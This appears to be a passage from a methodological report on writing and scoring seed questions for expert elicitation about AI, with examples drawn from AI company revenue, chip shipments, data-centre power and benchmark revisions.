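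A seed question on adoption should name the survey, quote its wording and give the date. One example is "In the Census Bureau's survey period ending 3 May 2026, what percentage of US businesses with employees said that they had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks?" The answer is 19.8%. Saying that each firm counts equally also helps, unless the analyst wants to test whether the experts know this.

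### Who counts as a user

OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly active users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026). The statement does not define "user", which could mean several things.

A company can count accounts or devices, or estimate the number of people. If it counts accounts, someone with a private account and a work account counts twice, while a family that shares one counts once. If it counts browsers, someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in counts twice. Someone who opens ChatGPT once every two weeks appears in every monthly count but only half the weekly counts. People who use OpenAI's models through another company's product may not appear in either count.

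The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of how much people use ChatGPT or pay for it. ChatGPT has 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 weekly users. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, which is about $2.20 a month per weekly user, and some of that money comes from businesses that don't use ChatGPT.

"More than 900 million" is also hard to score because it is a lower bound. Suppose an expert's quantiles are 800, 920 and 1,100 million. The true number would fall in her second bin if it was 905 million and in her third if it was 940 million. Most published user counts have this problem, because companies tend to announce round numbers after they pass them, at a time of their own choosing. The analyst can avoid it by asking what figure OpenAI stated, but then the expert is partly guessing which round number the company chose to announce.

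Nobody outside OpenAI can check its count. Anthropic's counts of large customers are better material for test questions because the company defines a large customer by revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to 30 September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. These figures are also lower bounds, but the company apparently rounds them to the nearest 50 or 100, so the later figure is uncertain by about 1%.

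### Run rate and booked revenue

Revenue has two common meanings in AI. Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a past period. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a year. The two are about the same for a company that isn't growing, but the leading AI developers have been growing so fast that the two figures can differ by a factor of two or more.

Anthropic has disclosed its formula. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, gives it as

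run rate = 13 × usage fees of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. The company warns that this is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under accounting rules, and that nobody outside has verified it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, collected the company's earlier statements. Here they are next to booked revenue:

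| Run rate stated by Anthropic | Booked revenue, nearest period | The same, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025: about $9 billion | All of 2025: $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| February 2026: $14 billion | First quarter: $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion |
| May 2026: over $47 billion | Second quarter: $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026: about $71 billion | Third quarter: $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion |

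The 2025 figure is from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026), and the first-quarter figure is the first half of 2026 minus the second quarter. The $71 billion run rate is slightly less certain than it looks, because NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* attributes it to the company, but Ehsan describes it as his publication's own calculation.

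There is a simple relation between the two measures. If the run rate grows by a steady percentage from R₀ to R₁ during a year, then

booked revenue = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀)

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2024 at about $0.9 billion. A year later it was $9 billion. Steady exponential growth between the two would have produced (9 − 0.9) / ln 10 = $3.5 billion of revenue over the year. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion, so more of the growth must have come early in the year than this assumes. An expert who estimates booked revenue from the two run rates alone can therefore be about a quarter too low.

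The same relation shows how unevenly the run rate can move. If both measures count the same sales, a quarter that averages $67.8 billion a year and ends at $71 billion must have started at about $65 billion. In that case, the run rate rose by about $6 billion in three months and by another $10 billion in October alone. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions claims that customers use less during the summer, and Anthropic says that holidays can affect the run rate.

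A few customers can also move the run rate. Willison repeats an anonymous story from Axios about a company that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no limits for its employees. If all of that spending was for usage within the 28 days that Anthropic's formula counts, it would add $6.5 billion to the run rate. The story may be exaggerated, but Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

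A question about "Anthropic's annual revenue" in November 2026 could thus have at least four answers:

- $4.6 billion, booked in the last full year
- $35 billion, the total for the 12 months to September
- $67.8 billion, the third quarter times four
- $81 billion, the run rate at the end of October

If an expert gives 30, 50 and 75 as her quantiles, each of these falls in a different bin.

Revenue comparisons between companies can also mislead if the companies use different accounting methods. When a cloud provider sells Claude to its own customers and keeps a share, Anthropic could record the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a cost (gross), or record only what it receives (net). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) claims that Anthropic reports gross revenue while its peers report net, which makes Anthropic look larger by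 comparison. Futurum, an analyst firm, wrote this in June, before the accounts were public, and said that the full filing would have to settle the matter. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's is a poor seed for a test question until someone has put both companies' figures on the same basis.

### What a stock-market filing changes

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had only company announcements and leaks to go by. In October Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. US rules require the full-year accounts in this filing to be audited, but allow unaudited figures for the most recent quarters. So the $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025 is about as reliable as revenue figures get, and the $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is slightly less reliable. The run rate is not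 part of the accounts.

The filing also shows that the earlier reports were largely accurate. In May, an unnamed source gave Reuters Breakingviews the same run-rate formula that appears in the filing, and Willison quoted it at the time. Press reports on the confidential draft put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, thezvi cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, about 1% below the official one.

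Anthropic's own announcements also hold up. The run rate of over $47 billion in May is close to the $46.2 billion a year that the second quarter implies. Some people had dismissed the announcements as unreliable, and Willison replied that misleading investors in a funding round would be securities fraud.

This record covers one company, and reporters had access to documents that were about to become public, so it doesn't show that every anonymous figure is this accurate. The best available check on OpenAI is weaker. The company's revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026 comes to $24 billion a year, and The Information had reported $25 billion for the end of February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The figures differ by about 4%, but both may come from the same source, and nobody can check either against published accounts. OpenAI has filed its S-1 confidentially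 and will probably list its shares in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

A revenue figure in a company's filing can include money that the company may not keep earning. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that train models on Claude's answers. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. This money still counts as revenue, so it doesn't make the answer to a seed question uncertain.

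Anthropic's shares are now listed, so the company has to publish its results every quarter. Its revenue for a quarter that hasn't ended yet would make a good seed question, because the definition is fixed, the company will almost certainly publish the answer, and no expert can look it up. The analyst should exclude Anthropic's employees, who may know the figure. The question should ask for booked revenue in the quarter and give the previous quarter's figure, so that nobody answers with a run rate.

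When an expert's ranges are narrow, rounding can change which bin the answer falls in. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $17 billion. If an expert's median is $16.98 billion, the answer falls in her third bin according to the article but in her second according to the filing. The analyst should take the figure from the filing.

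### A baseline four months out of date

Many seed questions give the experts a starting value, and because AI revenue grows so fast, a slightly old value can mislead them badly. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave $4.7 billion as the current figure. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with AI Digest, points out that the OpenAI part of this figure was from August 2024, although the survey was about growth from the end of that year.

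Epoch later estimated that the correct starting point was about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion without xAI. Many of the 421 participants seem to have multiplied the figure they were given by two or three. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

The reconstruction isn't certain either. Verdict puts OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2024 at about $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, well below Epoch's $5.5 billion. Rounding and growth may explain part of the gap, because $1 billion is a rounded number and a run rate from the last weeks of a growing quarter should be higher than four times the quarter's revenue.

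| Starting figure | Three times the starting figure | Growth needed to reach $30.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion, given in the survey | $14.1 billion | 6.5 times |
| $4.9 billion, from OpenAI's quarter times four plus Anthropic | $14.7 billion | 6.2 times |
| $6.4 billion, Epoch's reconstruction | $19.2 billion | 4.8 times |

By Epoch's figures, the old baseline explains about a third of the shortfall in a forecast that revenue would triple. The rest comes from underestimating growth. Epoch also considered whether participants had confused annualised revenue with the full-year total, which would have lowered their forecasts. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full-year total and 22 were too vague to tell. The survey's starting figure was annualised, so anyone who simply multiplied it gave an annualised forecast, even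 if they thought the figure was a full-year total.

In a classical-model panel, an outdated starting value would do more damage than the size of the error suggests, because it pushes every expert who relies on it in the same direction. It also favours experts who ignore it and remember a newer figure. At the growth rate of 2025, a four-month-old revenue figure is too low by a factor of about 1.7. A panel that met on 10 November 2026 with Anthropic's run rate from the end of September would have started from a figure $10 billion too low. The analyst should date each starting value and update it just before the interviews.

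## How much hardware, money and power does AI use?

AI developers spend much of the money they take in on computing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17 billion. Most of that spending is rent to cloud companies, which buy the chips, build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Seed questions could cover any of these purchases, but some of the answers are much more certain than others. Chipmakers publish their sales to the nearest $100 million, but nobody meters the total electricity used by the world's data centres.

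### Nvidia's revenue, and which quarter it belongs to

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter and breaks it down by market. It reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This figure is among the best-established facts about AI, but a question about Nvidia's revenue can have several answers if it doesn't specify the quarter and the market.

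Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so that quarter was the third of its fiscal year 2027. However, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) calls it "Q3 2026". Nvidia's own third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended a year earlier, and the company reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for it. An expert asked for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in "Q3 2026" could correctly give either quarter's figure.

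The calendar quarter from July to September gives a third answer. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) puts data-centre revenue at $89.0 billion for the 91 days to 26 July. If sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, July to September brought in

(26/91) × 89.0 + (66/91) × 107.6 = $103.5 billion

Epoch converts its chip estimates to calendar quarters in this way, although sales usually grow during a quarter.

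Nvidia also divides the same revenue into two business segments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives $106 billion for the Compute & Networking segment, 1.5% less than the data-centre figure. In the older accounts that Epoch AI used, the data-centre figure was about 1% smaller than the segment figure. The difference matters only to experts who give very narrow ranges, as people who follow Nvidia closely are likely to do.

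### What counts as capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as land, buildings and servers. The big cloud companies report it every quarter, but they don't all count the same things.

Leases cause the largest differences. Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported capital spending of $34.9 billion, including $11.1 billion of finance leases. It paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, partly because it had not yet paid for everything it had received. Either total could answer a question about "Microsoft's capital spending" that quarter.

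The totals also include things that have little to do with AI. Amazon's totals cover warehouses as well as data centres. Epoch attributes most of Google's spending to AI, but notes that Google does not consistently report the AI share. Adding up several companies' annual figures also mixes different periods, because their fiscal years differ. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so half of its fiscal 2026 fell in calendar 2025.

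Companies' spending plans are much less reliable than figures for their past spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in February 2025 that it would spend about $75 billion that year. It raised the plan to $85 billion in July and to between $91 billion and $93 billion in October, and spent $91.4 billion. An expert who repeated the February plan would have been 18% too low. A seed question should therefore ask what a company has already spent. It should also say whether leases count.

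No company reports the industry's total spending on AI, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. Adding Nvidia's revenue and the developers' compute bills to that total would count many of the same chips two or three times.

### Working out chip numbers from revenue

Chip companies rarely say how many chips they have sold. For Nvidia, Epoch starts from the revenue the company reports for computing hardware, which leaves out most networking equipment. It splits this by chip type, using managers' remarks to investors, and divides by an average price:

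chips sold = revenue from that type of chip / average price

The price is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for an early chip of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Revenue of $10 billion would mean about 303,000 chips at the low price and 238,000 at the high price.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave outsiders a rare check by disclosing total sales through October 2025, excluding China:

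| Chip generation | Epoch's model | Huang's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |

Epoch's estimates were about 8% too high for one generation and 15% too low for the other, which is good for an outsider. Nvidia's slide gave six million Blackwell GPUs because the company counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. An expert who relied on the slide would give twice the right number if the question counted chips in the usual way.

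The estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 chip were worse. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch cut its estimate of the total from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon had disclosed the number. Epoch had estimated that two large sites held about a million chips, then guessed what share of Amazon's fleet was elsewhere. If its count for the two sites was right, they held about three quarters of the fleet, a larger share than its model assumed. In January, an expert who gave the true number would have seemed badly wrong when checked against Epoch's estimate.

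In January 2026, Epoch also changed its assumptions about which versions of Google's chips were in production, which raised its estimate of the number of chips by 5% and of their computing power by 36%. This revision would have affected a question about the number of chips much less than one about their computing power.

### Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the chip company Broadcom arranges their production. Epoch's Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips are more powerful.

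Broadcom's revenue and the average price of a TPU give a rough estimate of how many TPUs it ships. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) reports that Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion for May to July 2026, and that 73% of it, or $12.2 billion, came from custom processors such as TPUs. The bank UBS put the average price of a TPU between $10,500 and $15,000, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026). If all $12.2 billion came from TPUs, Broadcom shipped between 0.81 and 1.16 million of them in those three months.

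But Broadcom also makes custom chips for other companies, including OpenAI. Another bank, HSBC, had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. With that share and Epoch's median price of $12,000 for the seventh TPU generation, the answer is

12.2 billion × 0.78 / 12,000 ≈ 790,000

These inputs are too rough to expect such a close match with Epoch's 800,000. Anthropic now buys TPUs too, and Broadcom had begun to ship a newer version whose price may differ.

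The two numbers may not cover the same months. Epoch normally reports calendar quarters, but when Broadcom announced its results in September, it gave only a forecast for August to October, of $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue. A seed question should give the months, not just "Q3".

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. If the interval for TPUs is typical, the true number of TPUs could be anywhere from about 530,000 to 1.2 million, with computing power equivalent to 1.3 to 3 million H100s.

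### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Counting chips treats a weak one and a powerful one alike, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed / H100's peak 8-bit speed)

| Chip | H100e per chip |
|---|---|
| Siyuan 590 (Cambricon, China) | 0.26 |
| A100 (Nvidia, 2020) | 0.32 |
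| Trainium2 (Amazon) | About 0.67 |
| TPU v7 (Google) | About 2.3 |

Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed is reasonable because developers now use 8-bit arithmetic widely, but the choice affects the result. The Siyuan 590 is worth about 0.26 of an H100 by 8-bit speed and about 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed. Comparisons between countries can change even more. The think tank IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips are counted at their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

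Peak speed also ignores memory, which limits how fast a chip can run a large model. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. It assumes a typical agent's workload, with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the results for all AI chips sold to date:

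| Measure | Growth, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Blackwell's share, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.6 times | 50% |
| Inference Performance Index | 4.6 times | 73% |

The 90% interval for the growth of 4.6 times runs from 4.2 to 5.1. It reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped, but not about the choice of measure, so the figure of 2.6 lies far outside it. The index also relies on calculated speeds. When Epoch tested one leading Nvidia system with the language model Kimi K3, the system reached only about half its calculated speed.

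The total also depends on whether unused chips count. Epoch estimates that about 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a lower total, more than 15 million, in January, probably because Epoch's sales data then ended in the autumn. An expert who answers 15 million may be remembering that older total or counting only chips in use.

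The growth rate of AI computing power depends on whether the measure is new sales or everything sold so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while the total stock roughly tripled during 2025. A test question should make clear which measure is meant.

### OpenAI's fleet, in gigawatts and in chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed the power capacity of its computing fleet over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures into H100-equivalents:

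| End of year | OpenAI's figure | Epoch's median estimate | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | About 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | About 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | About 920 |

The gigawatt figures come from OpenAI, and Epoch converted them to H100 equivalents (H100e) using its own assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented. For the end of 2025, the 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The H100e estimates rise faster than the gigawatts because newer chips do more computation per watt.

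The early figures are rounded, so a fleet reported as 0.2 GW could have been between 0.15 and 0.25 GW. The fleet could therefore have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 during 2024, although Epoch calls it a tripling. OpenAI's chart labels the last figure "2025E", which normally marks an estimate.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the fleet estimate. Press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate during the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100e and supplied 7.9 billion H100e-hours, which works out at about $2.03 per H100e-hour. That is within the $1.90 to $2.20 range Epoch used to price Grok 4's training, so the fleet estimate is plausible.

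Neither approach covers the computing that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch thinks including it would add about 25%, and at most 50%. A question writer who asks about "OpenAI's compute" has to specify whether to include it. Asking about the disclosed gigawatts avoids the problem.

### Announced, built and running data centres

Announced capacity can be many times existing capacity. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership between Broadcom and two investment firms to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 GW between them, assuming an internal OpenAI memo was right that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Developers have to construct the buildings, connect them to power and install the chips before announced capacity is usable, and each stage can lag months behind the one before.

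Power figures also differ in what they include. IT power is what the servers and network equipment use, while total site power adds cooling and electrical losses. The chips' own rated power is lower again, and Epoch's rule of thumb is that a site draws about twice that. In September 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. Taken as the power of the whole site, that implies:

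| What the figure covers | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Whole site | 946 MW |
| IT power, if cooling and losses add 20% | About 790 MW |
| Rated power of the chips | About 470 MW |

An expert who knows the site very well could be off by a factor of two if she considered only the chips.

Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment visible outside a building limits how much power the machines inside can draw. Permits can show how many generators or turbines the owner may install, and when. Neither source shows how many chips are inside, and a company may install cooling months before it needs it.

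In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that Colossus 2 was already operating as the first gigawatt cluster. Epoch estimated from satellite images that its cooling capacity was about 350 MW. Chip estimates also support the lower figure. According to Epoch, Colossus 1 and 2 together held about 550,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, with about 300,000 of them in Colossus 1. The remaining 250,000 would need only about 270 MW at the OpenAI fleet's ratio of 920 H100e per megawatt. Epoch's estimate did not approach a gigawatt until at least eight months after Musk's announcement.

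Epoch says the 80% interval for its data centre estimates is generally a factor of 1.5 either way. For 946 MW, that would be about 630 to 1,420 MW, though the power of such a closely watched site is probably known more precisely. Colossus 2 can serve as a seed if the question is about Epoch's estimate on a given date and specifies what the megawatts cover. Without those details, a question such as "How big is Colossus 2?" can't be scored.

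### Electricity

The electricity figures are the least certain of these. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the 2025 total is an average draw of about 55 GW. Colossus 2 at full power all year would account for 1.7% of the 2025 total.

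Such totals come from models. Analysts estimate how many servers are in use, how much power each draws, how busy they are and how much the cooling adds, and an error in any of these carries through to the total. Three estimates for 2025 show the spread:

| Source | When published | Data-centre electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, a research firm | November 2025 | 448 TWh |
| IEA | 2026 | 485 TWh |
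| Deloitte, a consultancy | November 2024, as a forecast | 536 TWh |

The highest of the three estimates is 20% above the lowest. If an expert gives 430, 470 and 520 TWh as her quantiles, each estimate falls in a different bin.

Estimates of data-centre electricity use can depend more on what they count than on how they are modelled. In January 2024 the IEA put consumption in 2022 at about 460 TWh, but that included about 110 TWh for cryptocurrency mining, which its later estimates leave out. Comparing it with the later estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 would wrongly suggest that consumption fell by a tenth, and an expert who remembers 460 could think that 415 is far too low.

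None of these totals is for AI alone, because data centres also store files, stream video and run banks' software. The chips in Epoch's January 2026 total had a combined rated power of just over 10 GW, so their sites would draw about 20 GW at full power, or 175 TWh in a year. That is 36% of the IEA's total for 2025. AI's real share was probably well below this, since companies bought many of the chips during the year and few chips run at full power all the time. The IEA's 485 TWh is usable for a seed question if the wording includes the agency, the year of publication and the exclusion of cryptocurrency.

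## How can an expert be scored when the answer is uncertain or revised?

Cooke's score treats every answer as exact, but many AI facts are not known exactly. Estimates of data-centre electricity use differ by 20%, and METR has published several time horizons for the same model. If the answer used for scoring is wrong, the error counts against the expert.

### What an error costs a good expert

Suppose an expert judges her uncertainty exactly right. The true values scatter around her medians in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so her 90% range extends 1.645σ either side of the median. The analyst has only measured values, which have their own independent normal error with standard deviation ω. The measured values scatter around her medians with standard deviation √(σ² + ω²), and her range catches a share of them equal to

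2Φ(1.645 / √(1 + (ω/σ)²)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Measurement error compared with her own spread (ω/σ) | Measured values inside her 90% range |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A quarter | 89% |
| Half | 86% |
| Equal | 76% |
| Double | 54% |

An error in the recorded answer does almost no harm if it is a quarter the size of the expert's spread. If it is as large as her spread, about 24% of answers fall outside her 90% ranges instead of 10%, so she looks overconfident although she isn't. Weather forecasters have the same problem with faulty instruments. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) shows that a perfect forecast looks too narrow when the data used to check it vary more than the real weather does.

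A revision can do as much damage in a single step. Take the ten-question example from the start of the report. This table counts the expert's answers from the lowest bin to the highest and shows what happens if one of them changes:

| Revision | Answers in each bin | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 |
| From the third bin to the highest | 2, 4, 2, 2 | 0.075 |
| From the third bin to the second | 2, 5, 2, 1 | 0.19 |
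| From the second bin to the third | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 |
| From the lowest bin to the second | 1, 5, 3, 1 | 0.71 |

Moving one answer across her 95% quantile cuts her score to a quarter of its previous value. She shared the panel with a colleague whose ranges were half as wide and whose accuracy was 0.014. If the revision leaves the colleague's record unchanged, the first expert's share of the weight falls from 92% to 72%. A revised answer can also affect the information scores, because the range used to calculate them has to include the answer. If the new value lies far outside all the experts' quantiles, the range widens and every expert's information score on that question rises.

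Such a revision happened in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025. One question asked for the best score by the end of the year on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 simple computer tasks and the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI gave the answer as 66.3% in its write-up of the results, and later changed it to 72.6% without giving a reason. If an expert's quantiles were 35, 50 and 70, the first figure would fall in her third bin and the second in her highest, which is the revision in the table that worsens her score.

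The survey's respondents could also give 80% ranges, and Epoch AI reports that 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges for OSWorld contained the answer. The appendix with that figure still lists the answer as 66.3%, so it isn't clear which answer Epoch AI used for the count. The revision could also have changed which bets won. The Manifold prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* used AI Digest as its source and was settled as 70% to 80%. The older figure would have settled it as 60% to 70%.

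Most revisions of this kind probably go in the same direction, because someone searching for the best score is more likely to overlook a result than to find one that doesn't exist. Errors in "best score" questions therefore tend to make the answer too low, so a normal distribution centred on the published figure describes them badly.

### Fixing the source and the date

For most AI figures, including time horizons, the easiest remedy is to ask what a named source published on a named date. The question needs the date as well as the source because a source can revise its figures. Manifold's question named AI Digest as the source, but AI Digest's figure for the same score changed.

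The drawback, as with the training compute of closed models, is that the expert has to guess the source's error as well as the truth.

The starting value in a question should come from the same source as the answer. In AI Digest's survey, respondents saw a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, from OpenAI's own tests of o3, but the final answer of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%, so anyone who extrapolated from 25% started from a higher score than Epoch AI would have given. For OSWorld, the starting score of 24.5% and the final score came from substantially different tests, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks.

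The experts' answers need a date too. The survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. People who answered in the first week and in the last week were therefore forecasting from different starting points, and scoring them together partly rewards answering late.

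### First releases and revised releases

If the answer doesn't exist yet, the analyst has to choose in advance which version of it to score against. Economic forecasters have long faced this choice. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a first estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter ends. It updates the estimate in each of the next two months and revises it again in later years, as better data arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives 1%, 2% and 3% as her quantiles. If the first estimate is 2.1%, the third is 3.2% and the revised estimate a few years later is 1.8%, the answer falls in three different bins.

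Economists have good reasons to score a forecast against either the first release of a figure or a later revision. The first release comes quickly and uses the definitions that the forecaster knew. Later figures use more data and are usually closer to what happened, but they can also include changes of definition that no forecaster could have predicted. Some researchers score forecasts against both an early and a late release and report both results. This requires the old figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia archives for such work.

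Economists also distinguish two patterns of revision, noise and news, which affect an expert's score in opposite ways. If the first release is the truth plus a random error, the revision removes noise. If the first release is the best estimate from incomplete data, the revision adds news, and the first release varies less than the truth because it leaves out whatever the agency hasn't learned yet. Suppose an expert's 90% range contains the final figure 90% of the time, and the typical revision is half the standard deviation σ of her forecast. With noise, her range contains 86% of first releases. With news, the first releases scatter around her medians with standard deviation √(1 − 0.25) σ, or 0.87σ, so her range contains 94% of them. The news calculation assumes that the agency's first estimate already includes everything the expert knows, which may overstate what the agency knows.

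AI figures show both patterns. Random variation in a single benchmark run is noise. Epoch AI's estimate of a secret quantity is closer to a best guess, so the true figure is partly news when it is later disclosed. An analyst who treats every published figure as truth plus noise may therefore correct for noise that isn't there.

A workable rule for seed questions on AI is to accept corrections of the same measurement up to a fixed date and ignore changes of method. METR's March 2026 correction of its fitting error would count if it came before that date, while Epoch's switch to a Bayesian index would be ignored because it changed the method. Somebody still has to decide whether a revision is a correction or a change of method. A later date also delays the scores, and a panel advising on a decision next month can't wait a year for better seeds.

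### Dropping the question

An analyst can also discard a seed whose answer turns out to be doubtful, but this can change the expert's score. In the ten-question example, dropping one answer from the third bin leaves nine, distributed 2, 4, 2 and 1, and the expert's accuracy falls from 0.31 to 0.20. She loses a question on which she did well, so her two answers in the lowest bin become a larger share of her record.

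Dropping a question can affect experts unequally, because one may have got it right and another wrong. If the analyst has already seen the answers, dropping it amounts to choosing who gets more weight. The safest procedure is to write the rule for dropping questions before the interviews. For example, the analyst could drop any seed question whose source has changed its figure by more than 10% by the time scoring starts.

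A strict rule of this kind also changes what the remaining seeds test. The figures that companies and researchers revise most are often recent and fast-changing, such as revenue, chip numbers and leading benchmark scores. Removing them leaves old, settled facts, which experts are more likely to remember.

### Drawing the answer many times

If the question is worth keeping, the analyst can describe its answer as a probability distribution. A computer draws a possible value for each uncertain answer, scores all the experts against these values, calculates their weights, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each round must use the same values for every expert, since each question has only one true answer. The result is a spread of scores and weights for each expert.

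In the ten-question example, suppose that seven answers are firm and three are uncertain:

- One answer is 66.3, and the expert's quantiles are 35, 50 and 70. If the analyst's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 7 points, the true value is above 70 with a probability of about 30%. Nearly all the other draws stay in the third bin.
- One answer is just below her 5% quantile on another question, with a 40% chance that the true value belongs in the second bin.
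- One answer is just below her median, with an even chance that the true value belongs in the third bin.

There are only eight combinations, so no computer is needed:

| Answers in each bin | Probability | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 2, 2 | 9% | 0.075 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 1, 5, 2, 2 | 6% | 0.19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 or 2, 3, 4, 1 or 1, 4, 3, 2 | 48% | 0.31 |
| 1, 5, 3, 1 | 14% | 0.71 |
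| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 14% | 0.83 |

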